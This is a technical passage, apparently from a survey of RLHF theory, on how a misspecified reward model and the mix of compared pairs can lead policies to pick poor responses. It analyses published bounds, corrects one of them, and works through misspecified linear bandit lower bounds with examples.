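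In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the policy failed because a single stray label determined the sign of one weight. Here, more data makes failure more likely. B has a 69% chance of winning the majority of 101 comparisons with A, which would give C the top score. With 10,001 comparisons, B is almost certain to win the majority.

The problem would be undetectable from the preference data, because the head with slope +1 predicts the A–B preference probability exactly. Its average KL divergence is therefore zero, and no model can do better on held-out comparisons of A with B.

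A few comparisons with C are enough to avoid the worst outcome. If slightly more than 1.2% of all comparisons are between A and C, the slope turns negative, which puts A first and C last. The loss in true reward is then 0.1 instead of 1. If annotators label random pairs from a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, that policy needs to produce C only 0.3% of the time. No linear head can put B first, because B's feature value lies between those of A and C.

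The KL divergence left at θ₀ can be estimated from real data, unlike ε∞. Xing does this with 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. Fitting one score per model loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The corrected loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08 in the log-odds. The misfit is small but statistically significant (p = 0.008), although p rises to 0.06 when ties are counted as half a win for each side.

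Each model has its own score in this fit, so limited features cannot be the cause. Xing suggests that voters notice some differences more easily than others, but acknowledges that pooling votes across prompts and voters could produce the same pattern. A small misfit on the compared pairs does not limit the error elsewhere, since the misfit in the A–B example was zero.

### How the choice of pairs moves θ₀

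In the A–B example, the annotators never saw the response that caused the problem, but the mix of pairs can also determine the ranking when they see every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO has the same kind of limit as reward modelling. The reward implied by the DPO policy minimises the KL divergence to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, so is the implied reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

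The paper's example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, while the policy can only express rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0). Each pair on its own would lead to a different θ:

| Pair compared | Value of θ that fits it exactly | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | −0.5 | Second, third, first |
| Second and third | −2 | Second, third, first |
| First and third | +1 | First, third, second |

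The second response is the best, but it ranks first only if θ is negative. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, θ is positive and DPO makes the best response less likely than it was before training. With θ = 1 and a KL penalty of β = 1, the expected true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ becomes positive once about 65% of comparisons are between the first and third responses.

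The reference policy in this example gives every response a probability of one third, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The paper concludes that coverage of all responses is not enough to guarantee a good policy. But the error ε∞ is 0.75 here, which is large for rewards that span a range of 2. The displacement bound depends on both coverage and this error. Coverage is good here, unlike in the A–B example, where a large coverage factor multiplied a small error.

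The same sensitivity appears when the features are perfect but the preference model is wrong. Xing considers three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model that fits a separate score to each. The log-odds that annotators choose the better response are 5ε for B against C and ε for each of the other pairs, where ε is small, so most choices favor the better response in every pair. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores still converge to about 2.7ε for A, 3.3ε for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. A returns to the top if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each other pair.

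Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when users have different rewards, DPO ranks responses by how often each one beats an alternative drawn from the dataset, which is called a Borda count. In an example based on a survey question about buying an electric car, moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some alternatives to others changes which answer ranks first, even with infinite data and complete coverage.

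### When the policy moves away from the data

RLHF changes which response pairs the reward model needs to rank correctly. Annotators usually compare responses from the supervised fine-tuned policy, but the reward model then has to score responses from a policy that moves further from that one with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this shift makes the standard estimate of the reward model inconsistent.

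The argument assumes that no parameter setting of the reward model reproduces the human reward. With unlimited data, training converges to θ₀, the best approximation on pairs from the original policy. But the next policy update should be estimated with θ_π, the best approximation on pairs from the current policy π. Once π has moved away from the original policy, θ₀ and θ_π generally differ, which introduces error into the estimated policy gradient. Even unlimited labels and unlimited reinforcement learning therefore may not lead to the best policy. If the reward model could represent the human reward exactly, the same θ would be best for every policy, and the shift in policy would matter only through estimation error and feature directions that the data don't cover.

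The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model with importance weights. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

π(y|x) π(y′|x) / (π_ref(y|x) π_ref(y′|x)),

which makes the old pairs stand in for pairs from the current policy without new labels. The paper proves that the expected loss of the retrained model approaches that of θ_π as the number of pairs grows, with an error bound proportional to the largest weight W.

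Such weights can be huge for language models. If the current policy makes every token of a 50-token response 20% more likely, the whole response becomes about 9,000 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of 83 million.

Even exact weights do not guarantee convergence. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have features 0, 0.1 and 1. Suppose developers refit the slope to each new policy, then optimise again from a uniform reference policy with β = 0.1. The uniform policy leads to a slope of about −1, and the optimised policy gives C a probability below 0.01%. Comparisons of A with B now dominate the reweighted data, so the next slope is about +1 and the new policy puts nearly all its probability on C. Comparisons with C then dominate, the slope returns to about −1, and the cycle repeats. According to the paper, corrected reward models do not necessarily lead to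 an optimal policy.

Its experiments use another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labels 278,496 training pairs and later judges how often the trained policy's response beats a reference response from the dataset. The baseline is PPO with a single reward model, except that the largest model uses GRPO, a related algorithm.

| Task and policy model | Baseline | One retraining | Two retrainings |
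|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Retraining improved on the baseline in every row, by a wide margin in summarization and by a few points in the chatbot task. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summarization rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows are from one seed each. All the models are small by current standards.

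It is less clear that the importance weights caused the gains. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its most recent version after each retraining of the reward model, instead of near the original policy. In an ablation on summarization with Pythia 1B and one seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty, with the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. So most of the improvement came from letting the policy move further in stages. Retraining added about 1 to 4 points, which is not far from the variation between seeds.

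The weights in the language-model experiments were also close to uniform. To control their variance, the paper caps them at 10 and raises them to the power 0.001. No pair can then count for more than 1.002 times its normal weight, and a pair that the current policy has made 83 million times less likely still counts for 98% of it. The retrained model therefore minimises almost the same loss as the original one. Exponents up to 0.03, which flatten the weights less, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, against 64.4% for PPO. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained without weights, which would show whether the weights matter.

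The gold model's labels also do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small the difference. The preference model is therefore misspecified, and the class of rewards may be too. The results cannot separate the effects of the two.

A toy experiment in the same paper is a better test of the argument. Its responses are points in a square, its true reward has many peaks and valleys, and its reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to represent that reward. It uses the importance weights without flattening. With standard training, the reward model was accurate near the initial policy but became less accurate as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell. When the reward model was retrained after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

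## How reward error becomes policy loss

Reward error does harm only through the policy trained on the learned reward. If the learned reward is close to the true reward on every possible response, we can bound the harm with a short argument.

Suppose r̂(x,y) differs from r*(x,y) by at most ε for every prompt and response, after allowing a constant for each prompt. Let π̂ be the policy that always picks the response with the highest r̂, and π* the policy that does the same for r*. Write J(π, r) for the expected reward of policy π under reward r. The policy loss splits into three brackets:

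J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*) = [J(π*, r*) − J(π*, r̂)] + [J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. Each outer bracket is at most ε, apart from the prompt constants, which cancel. So the policy loses at most 2ε.

No smaller bound holds in general. If two responses have true rewards ε and −ε and the learned reward is 0 for both, a policy that breaks the tie the wrong way loses exactly 2ε. The outer brackets also show that the policy loses reward if r̂ underrates the best policy or overrates the policy that optimisation selects. Errors elsewhere don't add to the loss.

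A KL penalty reduces the effect of small errors. Let f = r̂ − r*, and let π̂ now maximise E[r̂] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a single prompt, π̂ falls short of the best achievable value of E[r*] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) by exactly

β log E[exp(−f/β)] + E[f],

with both averages taken over responses from π̂. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, limits this to ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.01, compared with 2ε = 0.2. The advantage disappears once β falls below ε/4, and the 2ε limit then takes over.

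The best-fitting head has error ε∞ by definition, so the policy loss for that head is at most 2ε∞. RLHF would have this guarantee if preference training found that head.

### The same argument in inverse reinforcement learning

An early form of the result comes from a setting without preference labels. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) study a learner that watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, and tries to do as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. They assume this reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the current state, where each feature is between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

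Under that assumption, a policy's total reward depends only on its feature expectations, meaning the expected sum of each feature over time, with later steps discounted. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance t of the expert's, its total reward is within t of the expert's for every permitted set of weights. The algorithm therefore looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. In each round it finds the weights on which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, and then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to t. With discount factor g, this takes at most on the order of

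(k/((1−g)²t²)) log(k/((1−g)t))

rounds.

Abbeel and Ng remark that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a residual, the learner does worse than the expert by at most a constant times the largest residual, ε∞. They don't prove this, but it follows from the same splitting as above. The residual changes any policy's discounted total by at most ε∞/(1 − g), so it adds at most twice that to the gap between two policies, on top of the tolerance t. For a single step, the added loss is at most 2ε∞. For g = 0.99, the value in their gridworld experiments, the constant is 200. Those experiments use rewards that are exactly linear in the features, so they don't test the remark.

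Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has no coverage factor because it holds for all permitted weights at once, including the best-fitting ones. The algorithm never has to identify those weights, and they point out that it may never recover the expert's reward. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy maximises the score from one head, and the labels determine which one.

### A published bound for preference data

Nika and colleagues carry the 2ε term over to preference learning. Their Assumption 6.1 states that some linear reward is within ε_app of r* for every prompt and response. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r*, and the feature vectors have length at most 1. They also assume exact optimisation in both stages, and a policy class that contains the best KL-regularised policy. Theorem 6.1 then states that, with high probability,

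policy loss ≤ D + Õ(Λ√(d/n)) + 2ε_app,

where Õ hides constants and logarithms.

D, the loss due to regularisation, is at most β times the KL divergence of the best unregularised policy from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the best response to a prompt 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the loss for that prompt is at most 0.46. Nika and colleagues note that in RLHF, setting β to zero removes D.

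The second term is the estimation error. Its factor Λ is the largest coverage factor of any feature direction of length 1, so Λ is large if the comparisons barely cover some direction. Only the estimation error shrinks as n grows. The paper describes the last term, 2ε_app, as a constant that more data cannot improve.

The proof of this result has a gap. The result is attractive because it suggests that approximation error causes no more policy loss in RLHF than it does for a policy trained on the best-fitting reward.

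### The missing term

The proof, in the paper's Appendix G, splits the error of the fitted reward into two parts:

r* − r̂ = (r* − r_b) + (r_b − r̂),

where r_b is the linear reward within ε_app of r*. The first part costs at most 2ε_app, by the argument at the start of this section. For the second, the proof cites the paper's Theorem 4.1, which gives a term of order Λ√(d/n).

Theorem 4.1 assumes that r* is linear. Its proof uses Zhu and colleagues' bound on the distance between the fitted head and the true head, which holds only if the true head generated the labels. In Theorem 6.1 the labels come from r*, which is not linear, so the fitted head converges to the limit parameter θ₀ instead of the head of r_b. As the previous section showed, these heads can be up to ε∞/(2γ) apart in the Σ norm, however much data there is. Theorem 6.1 has no term for this distance. This objection applies to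 the version published at ICML 2024 and rests on the calculation here, not on a published correction.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows that the omission matters. The best-fitting line has an error of 0.095, so with unlimited data and β = 0 the theorem would limit the policy loss to 0.19. But training on comparisons of A with B gives C the highest score, and the policy loss is 1.

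Strictly, that example falls outside the theorem, because Nika and colleagues require true and predicted rewards between 0 and 1, and their linear rewards have no separate constant for each prompt. The example can be modified to meet these conditions by halving the rewards, adding a second feature to supply the constant, and adding another prompt whose comparisons determine that feature's weight.

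| Prompt | Response | Features | True reward | Linear reward r_b | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 0.7) | 0.4525 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | (0.07, 0.7) | 0.5025 | 0.455 | 0.55 |
| 1 | C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | D | (0, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | E | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose prompt 1 makes up 90% of the data. Annotators compare only A with B on prompt 1, and D with E on prompt 2. The linear reward r_b is never off by more than 0.0475, so the theorem allows a policy loss of up to 0.095. With unlimited data, the trained reward reproduces both preference probabilities exactly, but its policy picks C on prompt 1. C is worse than B by 0.5, so the policy loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

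The comparisons cover both feature directions, so Λ is finite (about 15) and the estimation term vanishes as n grows. The detailed form of Theorem 4.1 also contains a small regularising constant λ, which can be arbitrarily close to zero because Σ is invertible. The result does not require β to be exactly zero. With β = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, D is at most 0.011, and the policy still picks C almost every time.

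Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) also drop realizability in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, and define the learned reward as the maximum-likelihood solution with infinite data. They conclude that RLHF can produce a suboptimal policy even when the policy class contains the optimal one, because the fitted reward may deviate significantly from r*, which agrees with the example. However, their main results compare training methods and do not give the size of the loss for a given ε∞.

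### A corrected bound

Adding the missing term repairs the bound. Let θ_b be the head with the smallest worst-case error and θ̂ the fitted head. Let u be the average feature vector of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. Replacing the true reward with the best linear one costs at most 2ε∞, which leaves θ_bᵀu to bound. Since the learned policy maximises the score from θ̂, θ̂ᵀu cannot be positive, and therefore

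θ_bᵀu ≤ (θ_b − θ̂)ᵀu ≤ ‖θ_b − θ̂‖_Σ ‖u‖_(Σ⁻¹).

With unlimited data θ̂ equals θ₀, and the displacement bound from the previous section gives

policy loss ≤ 2ε∞ + (ε∞/(2γ)) K, where K = ‖u‖_(Σ⁻¹).

K is the coverage factor of the learned policy with the best policy as its baseline.

The result extends to n comparisons if Σ is invertible. The slope of the training loss at θ_b then has two parts. One comes from the gap between the true preference probabilities and those that θ_b predicts, and is at most ε∞/2 in the appropriate norm. The other comes from the randomness of the labels around their true probabilities, and it shrinks like √(d/n) whether or not r* is linear. Dividing by the curvature γ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

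‖θ̂ − θ_b‖_Σ ≤ ε∞/(2γ) + (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. Multiplying this by K and adding 2ε∞ gives the policy bound for finite data. In the setting of Nika and colleagues, K is at most 2Λ, so the term missing from their theorem is at most Λε_app/γ.

In the A–B–C example, K is 9 and the corrected bound is 1.90, while the actual loss is 1. Almost all of the gap arises because the proof replaces θ̂ᵀu with zero. Its actual value is −0.9, because the trained head scores C above B by 0.9. Including this value would lower the bound to 1.004.

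The corrected bound is too weak to be useful for many realistic values. L and B again limit the lengths of features and heads. With ε∞ = 0.05 and LB = 1, the bound is 0.34 for K = 1 and exceeds the largest possible loss once K is above about 8. Raising LB to 3 lowers this threshold to K = 0.6. The bound improves if the compared responses are known to be close in quality, because it depends only on the curvature on compared pairs for heads between θ_b and θ̂.

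A more serious limitation is that K depends on the learned policy, so nobody can calculate it before training. Nothing in ordinary reward maximisation keeps it small. K becomes large when the optimiser finds high scores in a direction the data barely cover.

### Pessimism with a wider confidence set

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues scores each policy by its worst reward over a confidence set of heads. When r* is linear, this removes the dependence on the learned policy. When r* is not linear, the confidence set eventually excludes θ_b, and the method's pessimism accounts for sampling noise but not for the error that remains.

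Widening the set solves this. Let its radius in the Σ norm be

R = ε∞/(2γ) + (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

so that it contains θ_b with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic score of the learned policy is then no higher than its score under θ_b. It is also at least as high as the pessimistic score of the best policy, because the learned policy maximises pessimistic scores. Any two heads in the set are at most 2R apart, so

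policy loss ≤ 2ε∞ + 2R K*,

where K* is the coverage factor of the best policy relative to a fixed baseline. With unlimited data this becomes 2ε∞ + (ε∞/γ) K*. The coefficient is twice as large as in the corrected bound for ordinary reward maximisation, but the coverage factor no longer depends on what the optimiser finds.

In the A–B–C example, unlimited data gives a slope of +1, the only value in the unwidened set. The widened set contains slopes from about −0.9 to 2.9. With A as the baseline, the pessimistic scores are 0 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.9 for C. The policy picks A and loses 0.1, within its bound of 0.57. With B as the baseline, the policy picks B and loses nothing. K* is then zero, and the bound falls to 2ε∞ = 0.19.

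The method requires the developers to know an upper limit on ε∞. In this example, if they assume any value below 0.05, which is about half the true value, every slope in the set is positive and the policy picks C again. If they assume far too large a value, the penalty outweighs almost any estimated improvement and the policy stays at the baseline. The developers can't determine the right value from the comparisons.

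### Approximation error as corrupted labels

Other theoretical work studies preference data that someone has tampered with. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true reward is linear but that an attacker may inspect the dataset and change the labels, features or both in a fraction ε of it.

Their results also apply to approximation error. For each pair, the best-fitting head θ_b predicts a preference probability within ε∞/2 of the true one. We can generate a label by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and declaring the first response the winner if the number is below its winning probability. If we use the same number for both probabilities, the two labels differ only when the number falls between the two probabilities, which happens with probability at most ε∞/2. Data labelled according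 to r* can therefore be treated as data labelled according to θ_b, with a fraction of at most about ε∞/2 of the labels changed by an attacker.

For example, with the best-fitting slope of −0.9, B would win 47.75% of the A–B comparisons, but it actually wins 52.5%. Changing 4.75% of the labels is enough to turn one dataset into the other and reverse the sign of the slope.

Mandal and colleagues replace maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which chooses the head and a fraction 1 − ε of the data together to maximize the likelihood of the data kept. They then feed the result to a reinforcement-learning method that tolerates corruption, or use pessimism over a confidence set when the data cover the features less well. The bound they prove on the policy's loss depends on this coverage.

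| Assumption about coverage | Growth of the loss with ε | Value of that factor at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Data cover every direction | Almost proportional to ε | About 0.01, before a slowly growing correction |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.1 |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) for small ε | 0.32 |

The full bounds also multiply these factors by terms that depend on the number of features, the coverage and the number of steps in the task. With good coverage, the dependence on ε is close to the linear dependence on ε∞ in the corrected bound, but it is worse under the two weaker assumptions. A bound that covers an attacker has to allow for more damage because the attacker can concentrate all the changes on a few informative pairs, whereas approximation error shifts the preference probability of any single pair by at most ε∞/2.

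Trimming helps against tampered labels that stand out from the rest, but labels produced by approximation error may not stand out. In the A–B data, a single head fits best when some of A's wins are removed, because they are the minority. Trimming 4.75% of the data in this way raises B's win rate to 55% and the slope from 1 to about 2. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak when coverage is this poor. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm also takes the corruption fraction as an input, and setting it for approximation error again requires knowing ε∞.

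### A bound that vanishes with more data

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in which every non-zero term depends on the sample size. It holds for general reward functions, including neural networks, and might seem to rule out a permanent loss of the kind derived above.

Chen and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted parameters θ̂ and the true parameters θ*. They assume that the true reward has such parameters, and their Assumption 5 ("Realizability") places them inside the space that training searches. Under these assumptions the model has no approximation error, so the bound covers only estimation error. They then show that the policy loss is at most a multiple of the distance between θ̂ and θ*, so the loss also vanishes with unlimited data.

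Chen and colleagues remove constants that appear in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues. In the linear case, they remove the λB² term, but good coverage already removes it, and their result requires the same coverage. The improvement is more substantial for nonlinear rewards, where their proof also removes the curvature term under additional conditions.

Those conditions are hard to meet. The gradients of the reward differences with respect to the parameters must span all d dimensions, which requires at least d comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound gives no guarantee if the gradients don't span the space. A linear head with 4,096 weights can satisfy this condition, but a reward model with seven billion trainable parameters would need at least seven billion comparisons. The nonlinear result also requires the radius of the parameter space to be below a limit that shrinks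 roughly as 1/d when the other constants are fixed.

One version of the bound depends only on the data and the learned parameters, so developers can calculate it without knowing θ*. They could use it to certify a policy, but if realizability fails, the bound can be far below the actual loss. In the A–B–C example, the bound on policy loss is about 4,400/√n at 95% confidence. With ten billion comparisons of A with B, it falls below 0.05, while the policy's actual loss is 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes realizability.

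The paper's experiment doesn't test this case either. It uses a network of 84 parameters to learn the reward of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. After training on 100 comparisons and then on 50 more examples chosen by the proposed method, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, compared with 0.68 when the extra examples were chosen at random. The high correlation means that the small network can represent the true reward almost exactly. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful error bound holds when the optimal parameters lie outside the space that training searches.

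## Why the error can grow with the number of features

In the A–B–C example, the policy picks the worst response because annotators never compare it with anything. A learner that chose its own comparisons could include that response, but its loss could still be well above 2ε∞, the limit for a policy trained on the best-fitting head. Research on bandit problems shows that the loss can grow to about ε∞√d, where d is the number of features.

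In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward, possibly with noise. Here the actions are the k possible responses to a prompt. In a misspecified linear bandit, every action has a known feature vector, and the rewards are within ε∞ of a linear function of the features. This learner has an easier task than the developers of a reward model because it observes rewards instead of preference labels and chooses what to query.

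### The exchange about good features

In 2019, Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed that good features are not enough to guarantee efficient reinforcement learning. Features are good here if linear functions of them approximate the value functions of all policies with a small error everywhere. Even with such features, finding a policy within a small multiple of ε∞ of the best may take a number of trials that is exponential in d.

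Van Roy and Dong responded to these lower bounds in a comment. At about the same time, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) adapted the negative result to bandits and added a positive one in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. If the learner accepts a loss of order ε∞√d, the number of trials it needs falls from exponential in d to roughly proportional to d. They credit Van Roy and Dong with proving a variant of this result with a different method, based on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the rewards of earlier actions never determine the reward of the next.

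*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) puts the dividing line between the two results at an error of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. The results are compatible because, if rewards span a range of 1 and ε∞ is above 1/√d, then ε∞√d is larger than that range and the positive result gives no useful guarantee.

### Spreading the queries

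Suppose the learner queries response a with frequency ρ(a) and fits a head θ̂ by least squares. Let η(a) be the residual of the best-fitting head θ_b, which is never larger than ε∞. The matrix G = Σₐ ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ plays the role that Σ has for comparisons. Without noise,

θ̂ − θ_b = G⁻¹ Σₐ ρ(a) η(a) φ(a).

The resulting error in the score of a response b is the average of η(a) φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a) over the queries. In the worst case, every residual has size ε∞ and the sign that makes its term positive. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

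|φ(b)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ_b)| ≤ ε∞ ‖φ(b)‖_(G⁻¹).

The factor multiplying ε∞ is the coverage factor of b. As with compared pairs, its root mean square over the queries is √d, so no choice of queries can bring the largest coverage factor below √d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice, which statisticians call an optimal design, makes the largest coverage factor exactly √d. The feature vectors of the responses it queries lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains every feature vector.

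The A–B–C example has a single feature, so √d is 1. An optimal comparison design would use only A and C, the pair with the largest feature difference. With unlimited data, the slope then converges to the best-fitting value, and the policy no longer picks C.

An exact optimal design can require d(d+1)/2 different responses, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Lattimore and colleagues use a near-optimal design with coverage factors of at most √(2d), which needs no more than 4d log log d + 16 responses, or about 35,000 for the same d. Every score is then within ε∞(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward, so the true reward of the top-scoring response is at most twice that, or 183ε∞, below that of the best response. This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. However, computing the design requires the feature vector of every possible response, and it is impossible to compute these for everything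 a language model could write.

With noisy rewards, their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it computes a near-optimal design over the remaining responses, queries them, fits a head, drops the responses that score clearly worse than the best, and doubles the number of queries for the next phase. The error in any score from θ̂, relative to θ_b, is at most

2ε∞√d + √((4d/m) log(1/α)),

where m is the nominal number of queries in the phase and α controls the probability of failure. More queries reduce only the second term. Over n queries, the cumulative loss, or regret, is at most a constant times

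√(dn log(nk)) + ε∞ n√d log n.

The second term grows in proportion to n, so the average loss per query does not go to zero. Its log n factor arises because the algorithm isn't given ε∞. In each phase it may drop the best remaining response and keep one that is worse by up to order ε∞√d. An algorithm that is given ε∞ can avoid this.

When the reward model is trained on comparisons, choosing the pairs with a design over feature differences keeps the coverage factor K in the corrected bound on policy loss to at most √d, which is 64 when d = 4,096. With unlimited data, the bound is then 130ε∞ if all reward gaps are close to zero, and 307ε∞ if LB = 1.

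These designs assume that the learner can query any response at any time. If prompts arrive from users, the available choices change from round to round, and an algorithm that ignores approximation error can fail badly. Lattimore and colleagues show this for LinUCB with two features and a linear part of the reward with weights (½, −½). For half of the rounds, the only available responses have features (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear part gives them rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but residuals of −ε and +ε change these to −ε/2 and ε/2. The fitted weights therefore converge to (−½, ½), with both signs wrong. In the remaining rounds, the algorithm chooses between a response with features (2, 1) and reward ½ and one with features (0, 0) and reward 0. Given enough rounds, it picks the second every time, however small ε is. Lattimore and colleagues, like Zanette and colleagues, repair LinUCB by widening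 its uncertainty estimates, which limits the amplification to about √d, but both repairs require knowing ε∞.

### One good response among a million

The lower bound relies on the fact that d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors, even though at most d can be exactly perpendicular. Lattimore and colleagues use the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to show that k unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of at most c if d is at least 8 log(k)/c². For example, 4,096 dimensions can fit a million unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most 0.164, or 10²⁰ if the limit is 0.3.

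Suppose the k responses have such vectors as features, and that one response a* has true reward R while every other response has true reward zero. The head θ = Rφ(a*) scores a* at exactly R and every other response between −cR and cR. Its error is therefore at most cR on every response, so ε∞ is at most cR, and R is at least ε∞/c.

A learner that queries any response except a* observes a reward of zero, whichever of the other responses is a*. The features don't depend on which response is a* either, so the learner can only try responses one after another, which takes (k+1)/2 queries on average. If it stops early and guesses wrong, it loses R.

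Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, restate the construction with the scale of the features made explicit. The hidden reward is

R = ε∞ √((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

For d = 4,096 and a million responses, R is 6.09ε∞, about three times the 2ε∞ that the best-fitting head would lose. The lemma requires k to be at least d, which holds here, and ε∞ to be at least 0.164 times the length of the feature vectors. The second condition can be met by dividing all features by a constant and multiplying θ by the same constant, which changes no score. The formula is conservative, because the largest inner product among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.11, which would allow a hidden reward of about 9ε∞.

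With more responses, the hidden reward is smaller but takes longer to find. For d = 4,096, the result of Lattimore and colleagues gives these minimum numbers of queries, on average, for a learner that must always find a response within the stated loss:

| Loss must be below | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 3ε∞ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4ε∞ | 3.9 × 10¹³ |
| 5ε∞ | 390 million |
| 6ε∞ | 750,000 |
| 7ε∞ | 17,000 |

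The upper and lower bounds both grow like √d, apart from logarithms, but they are far apart at realistic sizes. For d = 4,096 and 35,000 queries, the near-optimal design guarantees a loss of at most 183ε∞, while the construction rules out only guarantees below about 6.8ε∞. It would therefore be wrong to cite √d ε∞, which is 64ε∞ here, as a loss that some reward is known to force on every learner.

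### Why preference labels don't help

Suppose some method finds a good response from n comparisons. A learner that can query rewards can run the same method. Whenever the method calls for a comparison of y with y′, the learner queries both rewards and draws a label with the Bradley-Terry probability. These labels have the same distribution as the annotators' labels, so the method is equally likely to succeed. The learner makes at most 2n reward queries, so half the lower bound on reward queries is a lower bound on comparisons.

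In the example with a million responses, 50,000 comparisons involve at most 100,000 of them. If the good response is equally likely to be any of the million, it appears in the comparisons with probability at most 10%, so the learner's expected loss is at least about 5.5ε∞.

Label noise makes the search even harder. If ε∞ = 0.1, the good response has a reward of 0.61 and beats any other response 65% of the time. A single reward query would identify it, but distinguishing a 65% win rate from 50% takes dozens of comparisons.

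### Does sparsity help?

The construction uses all d features. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that a learner can avoid the factor √d if the reward depends on only s of the features, but that doing so takes a large number of queries.

Their most accurate method lists candidates by combining every set of s features with a fine grid of weights. It queries a response on which two candidates disagree by more than the approximation error could cause, which eliminates at least one of them. The final predicted rewards are all within 4ε∞ of the true ones, whatever d is. The number of queries is of order (1/ε∞)ˢ times the number of sets. A variant that uses fewer queries fits the weights of each set by least squares on a near-optimal design. This removes the factor (1/ε∞)ˢ, but the error rises to order ε∞√s.

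There are 8.4 million ways to choose 2 features out of 4,096, and about 10¹⁶ ways to choose 5. With a million responses, trying every response would take fewer queries than either guarantee requires, even for s = 2. Dong and Yang also prove that, for an allowed error Δ that is not too large, the number of queries must grow exponentially in sε∞/Δ, so it stays exponential in a power of s unless Δ is at least of order sε∞.

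They also propose compressing the features with a random projection, and claim that this takes far fewer queries when there are not too many responses. Projecting to p dimensions changes each linear score by up to about 2v, where p is of order log(k)/v² and k is the number of responses. Least squares amplifies both this projection error and ε∞ by √p, but the proof sketch applies that factor only to ε∞. The amplified projection error is of order v√p, or √(log k), which is about 3.7 for a million responses, while the linear part of the reward only ranges from −1 to 1. The theorem as stated also conflicts with the lower bound for large d, since it would allow a learner to find the hidden response after roughly √d queries.

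### When the factor would matter for language models

The hidden state of a language model is not designed to make good responses hard to find. The factor √d would appear in practice only if the features and the reward together met several conditions.

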